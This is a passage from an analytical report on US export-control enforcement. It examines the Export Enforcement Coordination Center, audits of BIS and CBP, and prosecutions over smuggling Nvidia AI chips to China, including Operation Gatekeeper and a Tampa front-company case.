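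If both agencies insist on leading, the dispute goes to the centre. *Export Control Enforcement* lists resolving conflicts "not settled in the field" as part of the centre's mission. The director and the deputies can try to broker an agreement, but in this example the director comes from HSI and one deputy from OEE. Each agency therefore has a colleague among the mediators, and HSI's colleague sets the agenda.

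If the talks fail, neither agency has to give way. The order gives no agency "exclusive or primary investigative authority" and lets agencies keep investigating under their existing powers, "jointly or separately". A separate clause protects every authority a department already had under a law, regulation or earlier presidential order. The director runs the centre's meetings and staff but does not command agents in Houston. E2C2 therefore cannot assign a case. The departments' leaders would have to settle the dispute among themselves, or the Justice Department could in effect settle it by choosing whose case to prosecute.

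The centre has little more power over information. Under the order, agencies "must share" intelligence and law enforcement information as far as possible, but only where this is consistent with national security and the law. The order does not specify who decides whether an agency has met that standard, sets no deadline for submitting a case to the centre, and provides no penalty for an agency that withholds a lead. It also rules out lawsuits to enforce its terms. Congress enacted a duty to share in ECRA in 2018, but the act gives the centre no role in policing it. When an agency refuses to cooperate, the centre can report the overlap, press for an answer and refer the matter upwards.

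This is still an improvement on 2006, when the agencies had no regular way to find such overlaps, but the procedure works best between agencies already willing to cooperate.

### The 2012 audit and illicit transshipment

GAO published its next audit of export enforcement on 27 March 2012, less than three weeks after the centre opened. The auditors paid particular attention to illicit transshipment, the practice of sending goods through an intermediary country to a destination the exporter has no permission to supply. The Texas dealer's route through Malaysia is an example. The auditors interviewed officials in Baltimore, Los Angeles, San Francisco and Washington, and visited Hong Kong, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which federal officials had identified as possible transit points.

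Some of the obstacles they found had little to do with coordination. Almost 3 million shipments left the United States every month, and CBP had allocated 658 of its 20,455 officers to outbound work, which covered passengers as well as cargo. Managers could reassign those officers at any time, and in Baltimore they often sent them to the airport to deal with arriving passengers.

The agencies also had few people abroad who worked mainly on export controls. Commerce had export control officers in six cities, and the one in Singapore also covered Malaysia and Indonesia. ICE had 70 offices in 47 countries, but its agents in Abu Dhabi spent much more time on visa security than on export controls. Foreign governments helped most readily when the goods were also under United Nations sanctions or on a major multilateral control list. This makes foreign help harder to get in chip cases, because the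 United States adopted its 2022 controls on AI chips on its own.

OEE also had other gaps that a coordination centre might be expected to close. None of its field offices had its own secure computer network, and 37 of its 95 investigators lacked the clearance needed for the most sensitive intelligence. An FBI agent told the auditors that this made joint cases harder. It also limits deconfliction, because an FBI agent who finds a match may not be allowed to tell the OEE agent what it is. OEE planned to install the networks during 2012 and was working to get clearances for the remaining investigators.

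Licence determinations were getting slower. HSI's Exodus Command Center, which forwards agents' requests to the licensing agencies, wanted a first answer within three days so that officers could act before a shipment left. For dual-use goods, the average wait rose from 19 days in fiscal year 2007 to 30 days in 2010. For the more formal rulings that agents need before they can get a search warrant, the average rose from 10 days to 81, and the goal was 45.

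Commerce replied that it had never agreed to those goals. Its own target for a first answer was 30 days, because its staff did a thorough review at that stage. It also pointed out that OEE agents sent their requests directly to licensing officers, so the command centre's figures left out much of the work. The objection is reasonable, but after nearly three decades of working together the agencies had still not agreed on how quickly an inspector should get an answer. Commerce had also stopped tracking its response times by then.

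The most important gap for detection was that the agencies had no shared view of transshipment. Officials told the auditors that the intelligence agencies were good at passing on leads about particular shipments. But the leads often went to a single enforcement agency, each agency kept its own data in its own format, and there was no formal process for combining the data to look for patterns. If OEE, HSI and the FBI each knew of one suspicious shipment through the same forwarder in Dubai, each might treat its own as an isolated case.

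The agencies also lacked a good way to measure success. HSI and OEE mainly counted arrests, indictments and convictions, and GAO warned that targets based on these counts could lead agents to choose less significant cases. The two agencies' combined totals probably included some joint cases twice.

GAO found it "unclear" whether the centre would solve these problems. The centre had opened nine months late because of building work and because the agencies had trouble agreeing on how it should operate. They were still writing its procedures, and nobody had decided whether they would share intelligence on trends as well as individual leads. Slow licence determinations might fall outside the centre's mission, since they were mostly the responsibility of the licensing agencies.

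The auditors also doubted that a headquarters office could reproduce what was working in some cities. Almost 20 US attorneys' offices had set up local task forces since 2007. The Los Angeles task force had more than 80 members from 17 federal agencies, and better access to one another's databases had reduced duplicate requests for licence determinations. The FBI's San Jose office aimed to conduct 90 percent of its export investigations jointly with ICE and Commerce. But the task forces were voluntary, and their success depended heavily on local personalities. Chicago and Dallas had none, although several agencies had export agents in both cities.

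GAO recommended that Homeland Security and its partners use the centre to build on this local cooperation, work with the intelligence agencies to create procedures for measuring transshipment, and develop measures of effectiveness for all the enforcement agencies together. It also asked the departments to agree on time limits for licence determinations. Commerce, Homeland Security, Justice and State accepted the recommendations. Because the centre was only weeks old, the audit is better evidence of the problems the centre inherited than of how well it has dealt with them.

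### The record since 2012

Most of the published evidence on the centre's later performance comes from ICE, which runs it. In its annual report for fiscal year 2024, ICE reported approximately 17,000 deconfliction requests since 2012, an average of a little under 1,400 a year over twelve and a half years. ICE did not break the total down by year, so the annual number may have risen or fallen over that period.

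HSI alone opened 1,503 export cases in fiscal year 2023, according to ICE. If HSI, OEE and the FBI submitted all their cases to the centre, the number of requests that year should have been well above the long-run average. Either the centre has become much busier than it used to be or many cases never go through it, but the published figures don't show which.

They also do not show how many requests produced a match, how many matches led to a joint case, or how often the agencies fought over which would lead. Those numbers would help determine whether concurrent jurisdiction wastes effort. If matches were common, that would mean the agencies often pursue the same targets. If they were rare, that might mean either that the agencies seldom overlap or that the searches miss the overlaps.

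The centre also produces some leads of its own, and in fiscal year 2024 its intelligence working group and joint campaigns sent about 49 to agents in the field. Of the centre's activities, this is the most likely to reveal smuggling that no single agency had noticed, and it partly provides what GAO wanted in 2012. But 49 is a small number for a partnership of 25 agencies that covers weapons as well as dual-use goods. ICE says the centre's efforts helped keep sensitive technology from adversaries, but it gave no examples and did not report how many leads became cases. HSI's own Counterproliferation Mission Center in Alabama, which serves HSI offices, developed 29 leads and supported 194 investigations in the same year.

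Recent audits of BIS point to a different weakness, in the information the agencies have to share. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) examined post-shipment verifications, the end-use checks that BIS makes after goods arrive. In fiscal years 2020 to 2024, BIS selected 642 exports to China and Hong Kong for these checks, or about one in every 14,600. Many of the other exports were ordinary goods that did not need checking, so the low rate is less alarming than it looks.

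The handling of the selected cases was worse. The inspector general found 99 verifications still open in the BIS case system, including 23 that nobody had carried out. Staff had not closed the other 76 on time, although BIS guidance gave them ten days to submit a favourable result and five to submit an unsatisfactory one. Half of those 76 had been open for more than a year. In five cases, staff had not opened the investigative lead that should have followed, and in 13 they had not put the Chinese parties on an internal watch list. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. Their computer system could not send reminders about overdue checks, so a supervisor had to open each record to see whether a check was overdue.

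The public version of the audit does not identify the 23 neglected checks, which concerned goods worth about $1.75 million in all, much less than a single large shipment of AI servers. The failure also affects coordination, because if BIS staff never turn a bad result into a lead, an HSI agent who submits the same company's name to E2C2 may get no match, and neither agency will know why. BIS accepted both of the inspector general's recommendations, that supervisors monitor each check until it is closed and that they report regularly to the assistant secretary.

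A month earlier, an audit of controls on Russia and Belarus had found similar faults in how BIS chose shipments for checks, recorded the results and followed them up. BIS agreed with four of its six recommendations, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026). Neither audit assessed the coordination centre.

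The departments that review licence applications also share information imperfectly. In a 2025 review, GAO recommended that Commerce work with Defense, Energy and State to give them access to all relevant information on each application. Commerce told GAO in December 2025 that it did not plan to respond further to the report's recommendations, and this one was still open in May 2026. The recommendation concerns licensing, but investigators later rely on the same files.

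### The agreement between HSI and BIS

On 26 March 2024 HSI and BIS signed a new memorandum of understanding that, unlike the 1993 agreement, reflected the agencies and the law as they then stood. Patrick McElwain signed for HSI, and Matthew Axelrod, then assistant secretary for export enforcement, signed for BIS. ICE said the main change was an expanded partnership in which the agencies would use additional authorities under ECRA to investigate export violations.

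ICE did not specify in its announcement which additional powers the agents would use. HSI already had broad customs powers, so the memorandum may have changed how agents worked more than what they were legally allowed to do. The two agencies wanted to avoid duplicate investigations, make better use of scarce investigators and strengthen cases for prosecution. They also wanted to reduce the danger of agents acting without knowing about each other, for example if one agency raided a warehouse where another was running an undercover operation.

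Axelrod said that BIS had worked on more than 40 percent of its major cases jointly with HSI. This suggests that the two agencies regularly cooperate on important cases, but he did not explain what made a case major. The figure also covers only cooperation before the memorandum took effect. ICE has since moved the announcement to its web archive, which carries a standard notice that archived material does not reflect current practice. Because the notice applies to the whole archive, it does not show that the agreement has ended.

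The memorandum covers two of the three main investigative agencies, but not the FBI. In February 2023 the Justice and Commerce departments had launched the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which brings FBI, HSI and OEE agents together with prosecutors from 14 US attorneys' offices to stop adversaries from acquiring advanced American technology, according to the Justice Department's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*.

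### Bills to put the centre into law

Because an executive order created E2C2, a president could abolish it or change its duties with another one. Several members of Congress have tried to establish it in statute. ICE's 2024 report credits HSI's work with Congress for the introduction of bills, including one that would codify the centre and create a fund for HSI investigations of Iranian proxies.

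In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney and Maggie Hassan introduced the bill most relevant to chips, the *Export Controls Enforcement Improvement Act of 2024*. It would have required the departments to send staff to the centre, which the order only encourages, and authorised $25 million for the centre in fiscal year 2025. The centre would have had to concentrate on transshipment and diversion, with semiconductors and advanced AI among the priority technologies and China among the priority destinations. It would also have had to give companies specific, timely warnings about diversion risks and report to Congress on whether to post more law enforcement officials abroad. These provisions addressed several gaps that GAO found in 2012, but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

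In April 2025 Senators Joni Ernst and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Global Hunt for Offshore Smuggling and Trafficking Act of 2025* (2025), which deals mainly with Russian oil tankers that evade sanctions. One section would place the centre permanently inside HSI, require its director to be an HSI special agent, and oblige 17 named agencies and offices, including OEE, the FBI and CBP, to send liaisons. The centre would become the government's "primary deconfliction and support center" for export investigations. But the bill omits the centre's duty under the order to resolve conflicts between agencies, and it would not let the director decide which agency leads a case.

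## Operation Gatekeeper, a joint investigation in Texas and New Jersey

On 8 December 2025 federal prosecutors in Houston announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation that OEE, HSI and the FBI had worked on together. Tyler Fox of OEE had sworn his affidavit in the case ten days earlier. The prosecutors had obtained what they called the country's first conviction for diverting AI chips and had charged two more men.

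Alan Hao Hsu, who lives near Houston, bought Nvidia chips through his company, Hao Global, and has pleaded guilty. Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, allegedly ran the crews that disguised chips before export. Benlin Yuan, who headed the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing computer services company, allegedly helped the smugglers try to recover chips that agents had taken. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty, so what follows about them is the prosecution's account.

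### Hsu's purchases and the stop in Atlanta

Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014 and left it dormant until October 2024. Over the next eight months he agreed to buy 3,872 H100 chips and 3,160 H200 chips for $160.8 million, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). The Wire China, a news site that read the court papers, identified the seller as Lenovo. The first order, for $10.8 million, was for 60 baseboards that can each hold eight chips. Hsu told Lenovo they were for a customer in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen.

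According to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*, Hsu travelled to North Carolina on 12 November to inspect the goods, and on 25 November the goods left for Singapore described as "Computer Servers". They then went on to Hong Kong. No agency stopped them, and at the time chips bound for Singapore needed no licence.

On 15 January 2025 a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Hao Global. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a second, larger order of 300 baseboards costing $55.6 million. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the user. Lenovo told The Wire China that it had made a standard domestic sale to a customer who lied about his identity and paperwork, and nothing in the court papers suggests that it took part in the smuggling. But because the named user was in Thailand, Lenovo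 had a reason to ask about the export as well as the buyer.

On 24 February BIS agents stopped the first instalment, 32 baseboards, in Atlanta. Court papers quoted in CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* refer to "incorrect and misclassified shipping information". The quotation doesn't show how the agents knew to look at the shipment. Someone may have noticed the export filing, a company that handled the goods may have called, or the agents may already have been following Hsu. Click2Houston described the investigation as a year long, which, taken literally, would mean it began around the end of 2024.

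On 14 March Hsu arranged for another load of chips to leave Lenovo's distribution centre, and it reached a warehouse in New York the next day. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips got to China, of which the November shipment accounts for only $10.8 million. If the estimate refers to Hsu's chips alone, most of them probably reached China after OEE had stopped his goods in Atlanta. Prosecutors have not said whether the agents let him continue so that they could identify his partners or lost sight of the chips when he changed his route.

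The US attorney, Nicholas Ganjei, also said that law enforcement had kept roughly $100 million worth of chips from going overseas, in addition to those it seized, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Hsu paid only about $53 million in all, so most of that $100 million must be chips he ordered but never paid for. Ending his business prevented those exports without officers having to find the chips.

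### The warehouse in New Jersey

On 10 May 2025 agents interviewed a representative of the logistics company that had received Hsu's March shipment. The company was holding 14 pallets in New Jersey and expected 26 more. Its client, a Chinese logistics firm, had sent orders that gave the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets but not their contents, which such paperwork normally describes. The representative had seen Nvidia's name on the goods and gave the agents photographs.

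It is not clear what led the agents to this company. Fox writes that agents already "investigating this scheme" received information about the pallets on 10 May, the day of the interview. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that a person had reported the smuggling "out of the goodness of their heart", although the site's reporter wrote that the source was unclear. The agents may instead have traced Hsu's March shipment to the company and asked for the interview themselves. In that case, the earlier stop in Atlanta would have helped lead to the discovery.

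Two days later an undercover OEE agent spent about an hour in the warehouse. He watched two workers cover Nvidia labels with ones that read "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand. One worker told him in Mandarin that the change was for "export purposes". When the agent returned with another BIS agent on 13 May, the boxes had new labels describing the contents as an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan. BIS removed the goods that day.

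Christopher O'Neill, an OEE agent in New York, described the relabelling in a separate affidavit against Gong. Gong allegedly sent workers to warehouses through a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses", and paid one of them in cash or by cheque. That worker said he had done four or five of these jobs. On 29 April a member of the chat reported finishing 60 units, which O'Neill takes to mean baseboards. At the price Hsu paid for his first 60, that day's work would have disguised equipment worth almost $11 million. A port officer who opened one of these boxes would have found labels that matched the export declaration, and would have needed to recognise an Nvidia baseboard by sight to notice the false label.

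The smugglers thought the undercover agent had stolen the pallets. On 20 May the agent began exchanging messages with a man who spoke for the owners and offered $1 million for the pallets' return. OEE went along with the offer, and the money was to go to a bank account that the US government had set up in Houston. The account also gave the Texas prosecutors a local connection to events in New Jersey.

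The smugglers insisted on counting the goods before they paid. Yuan allegedly supplied six inspectors, at least four of them his company's employees, and agreed to tell them not to mention China. On 27 May undercover agents watched the inspectors open every box and check it against a list. The $1 million was then wired to Houston. Three lorries arrived the next morning to collect the goods, and BIS agents detained everything.

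The $30.3 million inventory included 91 H200 baseboards, 20 baseboards with older A100 chips, 23 baseboards that BIS could not identify because of the altered labels, and 31 servers. The network could have continued without Hsu, who had not supplied all of this equipment. Two bills of lading in the warehouse listed a Massachusetts retailer as the seller, and an invoice showed an Australian company buying 100 H200s.

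On the day of the detention, one of Yuan's colleagues proposed what an inspector should say "if DHS reaches out", and Yuan worried about how little time they would have if the Department of Homeland Security investigated. Fox took the messages to mean that Yuan and the colleague thought Homeland Security had taken the goods, although another member of the network had named the Commerce Department in a group chat that day. The mistake is understandable because Homeland Security's officers do most inspections at ports. After BIS sent its detention notice on 3 June, the suspects named the right agency.

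OEE can detain goods in a warehouse without a criminal charge, and the notice that it had done so produced evidence that a quiet seizure might not have. BIS wanted invoices and proof of payment, so the suspects had to decide which company would pose as the buyer. One of their planning documents warned that a Colorado company in the chain was a shell that could not survive close scrutiny by BIS, and suggested building it a website. It also warned that BIS might obtain a Singapore company's bank transfer records. Yuan objected that the dates on the altered papers would be wrong and that investigators would notice. These exchanges are a large part of the case against him.

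### Two months of filings for adapters

In May 2025, agents searched the AES records of a shipping company and found that it had been declaring "adapter" goods since 12 March, 16 days after the stop in Atlanta. The filings continued until at least 13 May, when BIS emptied the warehouse. The company declared an air freight facility near Toronto's airport as the destination, but agents believe that at least one load from mid-March went to Hong Kong.

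Fox dates the search to May but gives no day, and O'Neill cites the same records without dating the search. By then, the logistics company's representative had told the agents that every load it handled for the Chinese firm went on to this shipping company, which gave them a name to search for. The only search on record therefore followed from the representative's statement and came about two months after the first false filing.

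Someone may have looked earlier without the affidavit mentioning it. The affidavit only had to show probable cause, and Fox states that he left out much of what he knew. He had no reason to mention an earlier search that found nothing, or a CBP officer who had doubts about one shipment and let it go. But if anyone became suspicious before May, the filings still continued.

OEE agents searched CBP's system without any reported delay, so access does not seem to have been their difficulty. However, sharing access to the system does not correct false entries in it.

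These filings would have been much harder to find without a name to search for. Exporters of harmless electronics also declare that they need no licence, and neither agent says how many of them leave the classification field blank. Some details were still odd. The shipping company had only begun to use these descriptions in March, and a freight facility has no use of its own for adapters. The filings named as exporter a Colorado company at a shared office. The agents went there and found that nobody had heard of the company, but they could not visit every unfamiliar exporter.

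Investigators might have had a better chance if they had combined the filings with what they could learn about Hsu after Atlanta. His bank records would have led them to Fortune Global, which had paid him in January. A bill of lading from the week of 11 March named a Hong Kong logistics company that had paid him the same amount. The Wire China identifies that company as Fortune Global. Anyone with both documents could have connected Atlanta to New York before 10 May. But it is not known when investigators obtained Hsu's bank records, and they seem to have read the bill of lading only after they visited the shipping company on 16 May. A search of AES for Fortune Global would have found nothing if the filing gave only the address near Toronto. Better sharing among government agencies would not have been enough, because a private company held one of the two documents.

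An inside source helped agents intercept a smaller shipment. On 28 May an employee of Yuan's company, who was cooperating with the investigation, told agents that Nvidia chips were in its Virginia office. He kept them informed while the smugglers had him remove the labels, and agents then followed the chips to a warehouse in New Jersey. When BIS agents visited on 3 June, the boxes were marked "Contactor controllers" and the packing slip named a customer in Germany. After the visit the smugglers changed the freight forwarder and the paperwork, and booked the chips on a flight to Taiwan. BIS detained the chips on 6 June, two days before departure, and found 85 A100s worth about $663,000.

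A computer search for "adapters" would not have found this load, and its destination changed while agents were watching it. They kept track of it because they had known where it was from the start. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, asked in The Wire China how many more schemes like this one are running in the United States. Operation Gatekeeper does not show how many there are, but it gives some reason for concern, because agents made much of their progress after a logistics company and an employee talked to them. Other smugglers may use people who do not talk.

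### The part played by HSI and the FBI

The investigators came from the Dallas offices of OEE and HSI and the FBI's offices in New York and Washington, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. BIS is the only agency that the two affidavits credit with a particular step. Fox says some of his information came from Homeland Security and HSI, without specifying what. He lists the FBI as a fellow investigator but attributes no particular fact to it.

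HSI's most likely contribution was the arrest of the worker who had spoken to the undercover agent. Agents in New York arrested him on 29 May on a charge of entering the country unlawfully near McAllen, Texas. Neither affidavit names the agency that made the arrest, so HSI's role is an inference from the charge. Immigration offences are ordinary work for ICE, HSI's parent agency, but not for OEE. After his arrest, the worker explained how Gong had hired and paid him, and his account is central to the case against Gong.

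The FBI's contribution is harder to trace. Roman Rozhavsky, assistant director of its Counterintelligence Division, praised cooperation between the agencies in the government's announcement. This suggests that the FBI treated the case at least partly as a counterintelligence matter, although prosecutors have not charged anyone with spying and declined to speculate about whether foreign governments were involved. If the FBI supplied intelligence, prosecutors would have kept it out of a public affidavit. *Operation Gatekeeper* (2025), published by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, lists the head of the FBI's New York office, the head of OEE's Dallas office and a special agent from HSI as participants in the press conference, but attendance is poor evidence of who did the work.

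The government appears to have made more seizures than the affidavits describe. The U.S. Department of Justice reported seizing over $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash. The New Jersey goods, the 85 A100s and the $1 million payment come to about $32 million, and the Atlanta baseboards would add about $6 million at the average price in Hsu's order. That leaves at least $12 million in seizures that the published accounts do not explain, some of which HSI, CBP or the FBI may have made.

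Operation Gatekeeper is therefore good evidence that OEE can run a complicated investigation with two other agencies without an open dispute, though only weak evidence that those agencies made the smuggling easier to detect. An affidavit would not normally mention a dispute over who should lead, so the lack of one in these papers is little reason to think none occurred.

### The charges and the dispute over White House records

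Agents arrested Hsu in May 2025. He and Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October to smuggling and unlawful export activities, while the case was still sealed. Hsu agreed to cooperate, which may reduce his sentence, and remained free on bond. The court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026.

Agents arrested Yuan on 28 November and Gong on 3 December. Prosecutors charged Yuan with conspiring to violate ECRA and Gong with conspiring to smuggle goods. OEE agents swore both complaints, although only Yuan's charge came under the statute that Commerce administers. A grand jury indicted the two men later in December.

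Hours after the announcement in Houston, President Trump wrote on social media that he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China. Lawyers for one defendant then argued that more information about the president's dealings with Nvidia and China might help prove their client's innocence, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). Early in June 2026 the judge, Kenneth Hoyt, ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished presidential material on the policy change. He reasoned that the president and the Justice Department together make up the branch of government that prosecutes. He had indicated that he would dismiss the case if the government did not comply.

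The Justice Department replied that the communications were privileged and asked Hoyt to reconsider. Late on 15 June, the day the trial was due to start, he withdrew the demand in the last paragraph of an order postponing the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

The prosecutors have the better legal argument, because the chips needed a licence for China when the defendants allegedly tried to export them. The president's later decision to allow some sales does not change that. Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council official, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department must still prosecute violations of the rules as they stood at the time. But a jury may find it harder to see exports as dangerous when the president has since decided to allow them. Aaron Zelinsky, a former national security prosecutor, told Bloomberg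 Tax that the government was sending "mixed messages" about the importance of its controls.

Liz Cannon, who used to supervise export cases at the Justice Department, suggested that prosecutors call a Commerce licensing officer to testify that the president's remarks had not changed the rules in force at the time. HSI or the FBI would have needed the same witness if either had brought the case alone. In mid-June 2026, the trial of Yuan and Gong had no new date.

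## The Florida shipments and the role of Homeland Security and Customs

Nearly three weeks before prosecutors in Houston announced Operation Gatekeeper, agents arrested four people over a smaller scheme run from Tampa, Florida. HSI, BIS and the Defense Criminal Investigative Service, which works for the Pentagon's inspector general, investigated the case, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). The department did not list the FBI among the investigating agencies, although the indictment links the chips to China's military modernisation.

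Two of the defendants, Hon Ning Ho of Tampa and Cham Li of California, owned a company called Janford Realtor. Jing Chen was living in Tampa on a student visa. According to the indictment, as reported by Fortune (2025), Brian Raymond was the chief executive and sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia chips. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (1 December 2026) still treats the scheme as an allegation. It mentions guilty pleas and judgments in five chip cases but does not tie any of them to Tampa. The account below is therefore the prosecution's.

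### The front company

Prosecutors say Janford Realtor bought Nvidia chips from Raymond's company in Alabama and sent them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Despite its name, Janford never took part in a property deal. The alleged conspiracy began in September 2023 and was funded with more than $3.89 million from China. Brodkin (2025), in *Tech company CTO and others indicted for exporting Nvidia chips to China*, reported that the indictment lists nine wire transfers of between $237,248 and $1,150,000. Two Chinese companies sent money to Janford and to Raymond's business, and the defendants allegedly paid each other commissions on the sales.

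The money laundering charges concern these transfers. Under 18 U.S.C. 1956, sending money into the United States to promote smuggling is a crime even if the sender earned the money honestly. The statute lists Homeland Security, but not Commerce, among the departments whose agents may investigate. HSI therefore had a clearer legal basis than OEE for tracing the transfers, though the Justice Department has not said which agency did so.

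Raymond's alleged involvement made the scheme harder to detect. A deceived seller may become suspicious and refuse the order or call the authorities, but Raymond had no reason to report his alleged accomplices. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes another case, in which a company did refuse. In October 2023, one of three men now facing charges allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, of which 600 held chips that needed a licence for China. The men claimed that the users were in Thailand. One company's compliance controls blocked the purchase, and a second order, for 500 servers, also failed, so CBP never had a shipment to inspect.

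The Tampa company was an odd front for chip exports. Greg Kehoe, the US attorney there, asked why a realty company was sending chips to Malaysia and Thailand and called it "a round peg in a square hole", according to FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*. In May 2025, after the first two shipments had reached China, Ho tried to change the company's name to Janford AI Solutions Realty, which would have looked a little less out of place on an invoice or export filing. Kehoe did not tell FOX 13 whether the mismatch led agents to the company or whether they noticed it later.

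### Two exports that succeeded and two that failed

The first two exports delivered 400 A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. The third would have consisted of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100 chips, and the fourth of 50 separate H200 chips. The Justice Department announced that "law enforcement" had disrupted both attempts, but did not name the agency or give a place or date.

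Prosecutors are seeking forfeiture of the 50 H200s, so agents had probably seized them. The announcement does not mention forfeiture of the supercomputers, perhaps because agents broke up that deal before the defendants took delivery, or because the machines belonged to an innocent seller. HSI, BIS or the Defense Criminal Investigative Service could have stopped either attempt. CBP could also have held the goods, since a list of investigating agencies would not necessarily include the officers who stopped a crate at an airport.

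Whoever stopped the Florida shipments probably had evidence from outside the export papers. Chips going to Malaysia or Thailand generally needed no licence then, so an officer who found a correctly declared crate of H200s would have had little reason to hold it. To justify a seizure, the government needed evidence that the chips would be sent on to China or that somebody had lied in the filing. Investigators usually get such evidence from messages, bank records or informants.

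The charges differ a good deal between the defendants. All four also face charges of conspiring to violate ECRA and conspiring to launder money.

| Defendant | ECRA violations | Smuggling | Money laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hon Ning Ho | 4 counts | 3 counts | 9 counts |
| Brian Raymond | 2 counts | 1 count | 7 counts |
| Cham Li | 1 count | 1 count | None |
| Jing Chen | 1 count | 1 count | None |

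Ho's four ECRA counts match the number of exports, which suggests that prosecutors hold him responsible for all of them. Brodkin reported that after the arrests, Raymond was free on bond while the other three remained in custody. Corvex, a cloud computing company, had named Raymond its chief technology officer nine days before his arrest. It said that he had been a consultant, that it had withdrawn its job offer and that it had no part in the alleged conduct.

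At Li's hearing in California, a prosecutor said Li had boasted in text messages about his father doing similar business for the Chinese Communist Party. In 2006, FBI managers who regarded every technology case involving China as counterintelligence would have had a strong claim to lead such an investigation. The Tampa case suggests that other agencies can now take one to indictment themselves, although the FBI may have supplied undisclosed intelligence.

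### How Customs selects a shipment

The exporter or its agent must file in AES at least two hours before scheduled departure for goods leaving by air, and at least 24 hours before loading for goods leaving by ship. If the system accepts the filing, it returns a transaction number, which the exporter gives to the carrier as proof. The automatic checks at this stage catch missing or inconsistent entries, and would reject a filing that claimed a licence but gave no licence number. They can't verify that the goods in the crate match the description.

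CBP then runs the filings through its Automated Targeting System. According to Homeland Security's privacy assessment, the system compares export data with a set of rules to help officers identify cargo that may be leaving unlawfully. The result gives officers a reason to look more closely, but they still decide whether to stop the shipment.

CBP keeps the rules secret, but a system of this kind can look for names that investigators have already entered or for unusual combinations, such as a new exporter sending expensive electronics to a known transit country. Suppose Janford was the exporter named on the filings for the A100s. A search for known names would have flagged it only if an agency had already become suspicious and told CBP. A search for unusual combinations might have flagged it sooner, but would also have flagged many honest small dealers. The filing has no field for the exporter's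 line of business, so somebody would have had to notice the word "Realtor".

The first method depends on other agencies sharing names with CBP. If OEE opens a case on a company and does not tell CBP, CBP scores the company's next shipment as it would an unfamiliar company's. An agency may have a sound reason to withhold a name, because delaying a shipment can alert a smuggler its agents are watching. But CBP then can't help find other shipments from the same people.

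### What happens when an officer holds a crate

An officer who wants to examine a shipment tells the airline or cargo handler not to load it, and then X-rays or opens it. Border search law allows this without a warrant. If the officer finds what looks like a controlled chip, the next question is whether the exporter needed a licence.

For a chip, that question usually goes through HSI's Exodus Command Center to BIS, where licensing staff examine the technical details, the destination and the parties. An officer at an airport may therefore need three organisations to get an answer, while an OEE agent who works in the same building as the licensing staff can ask them directly.

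An officer with two hours' notice can rarely expect an answer before the flight leaves, since even initial answers took weeks when GAO looked at them in 2012. The question should be easier to answer for a clearly labelled H200, because BIS has already decided how to classify such chips, than for a baseboard with false labels, which someone would first have to identify.

Even an immediate answer from BIS might not have stopped the Tampa A100s, because BIS could have correctly said that a shipment to a Malaysian customer needed no licence. EconoTimes reports that shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore in a Los Angeles case also had papers that appeared valid when they left.

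The licensing rule of November 2026 closes part of this gap, but it does not apply to buyers headquartered in the United States. Smugglers may respond by presenting the foreign buyer as a branch of an American company like Janford Realtor, which had a Tampa address. An officer would then have to find out who really controls the company.

Officers can still act if they learn the truth about a shipment after the aircraft has left. Under 15 CFR 758.8, BIS or a customs officer with reasonable grounds to believe that an export breaks the rules can order the carrier to return the goods or unload them at a port along the way. The order is most useful while the goods are still with an airline or shipping line that does business in the United States. The carrier can no longer return them once a smuggler's partner has collected them in Kuala Lumpur.

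### How long the government can keep the goods

Customs law gives importers, but not exporters, the protection of a timetable. CBP has five working days after goods arrive for examination to release or detain them, and if it makes no final decision within 30 days, the law generally treats this as a refusal that the importer can challenge.

After a seizure, the owner normally has 30 days from the date CBP mailed the seizure notice to ask it to return the goods. The owner can instead contest the forfeiture in court. A federal law of 2000 sets deadlines for the government in many forfeiture cases, but Congress exempted seizures under the customs laws and under 22 U.S.C. 401, the main statute on illegal exports.

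The Constitution still forbids unreasonable delay. In *United States v. $8,850* (1983), customs officers had seized undeclared cash from a traveller at Los Angeles airport, and the government waited 18 months before asking a court for forfeiture. The Supreme Court accepted the delay after considering its length, the reasons for it, whether the owner had pressed for a hearing and whether the wait had harmed her defence. Under that test, agents could probably keep a server for many months while they investigated its buyer. An honest exporter could suffer badly meanwhile, because AI chips lose value quickly as new models come out.

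This makes the initial decision to hold a shipment more important. Officers who are quick to detain goods will stop more smuggling, but they will also delay more lawful exports, and exporters have few ways to hurry the officers.

### The small share of exports that officers inspect

By GAO's 2012 figures, each CBP officer on outbound work would have had more than 4,500 shipments a month to consider, even if the officers had spent no time on passengers.

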